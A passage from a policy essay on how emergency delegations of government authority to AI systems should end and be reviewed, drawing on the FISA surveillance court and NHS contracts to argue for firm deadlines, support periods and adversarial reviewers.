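A grid system that shut down at noon during an attack could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. Schwab's warning about governors' powers applies here too, since an automatic deadline can arrive when nobody can extend it. The ARTICLE ONE Act allows for one such case by delaying the start of its 30-day period if an attack stops Congress from meeting.

Another difficulty is that the bill would terminate any contract made under emergency authority when the emergency ends. That is sensible for a border wall, but for an AI system it could remove the supplier's help just when officials need that help to take over from the system. European law requires a transition period for this reason. It would be better to end the system's authority to act on the fixed date and keep the support contract for a limited time afterwards. The time limit has to be firm, because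 the NHS's "transition and exit" contract with Palantir led to a new contract with Palantir.

### Does review make a delegation look better than it is?

Formal review can also protect a delegation that people ought to take back. By 2013, judges on America's secret surveillance court, who heard only the government's side, had approved the bulk collection of phone records more than 30 times. Officials cited those approvals to defend the programme, which an appeals court later ruled unlawful.

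A committee that renews an AI system's authority every two months without understanding what the system does could give it the same kind of protection. Public consultation, which Caputo recommends partly because it adds legitimacy, could also protect the system if officials collect comments and change nothing. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger, that the people who sign the approvals may be there only to take the blame when something goes wrong.

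If there were no review, officials could keep the system without giving any reasons. But reviewers need to hear from somebody whose job is to argue against renewal. In 2015 Congress told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers in important new cases, unless it found that inappropriate. A committee overseeing an AI system could similarly pay independent engineers to argue for taking the work back, and publish how often it agrees with them.
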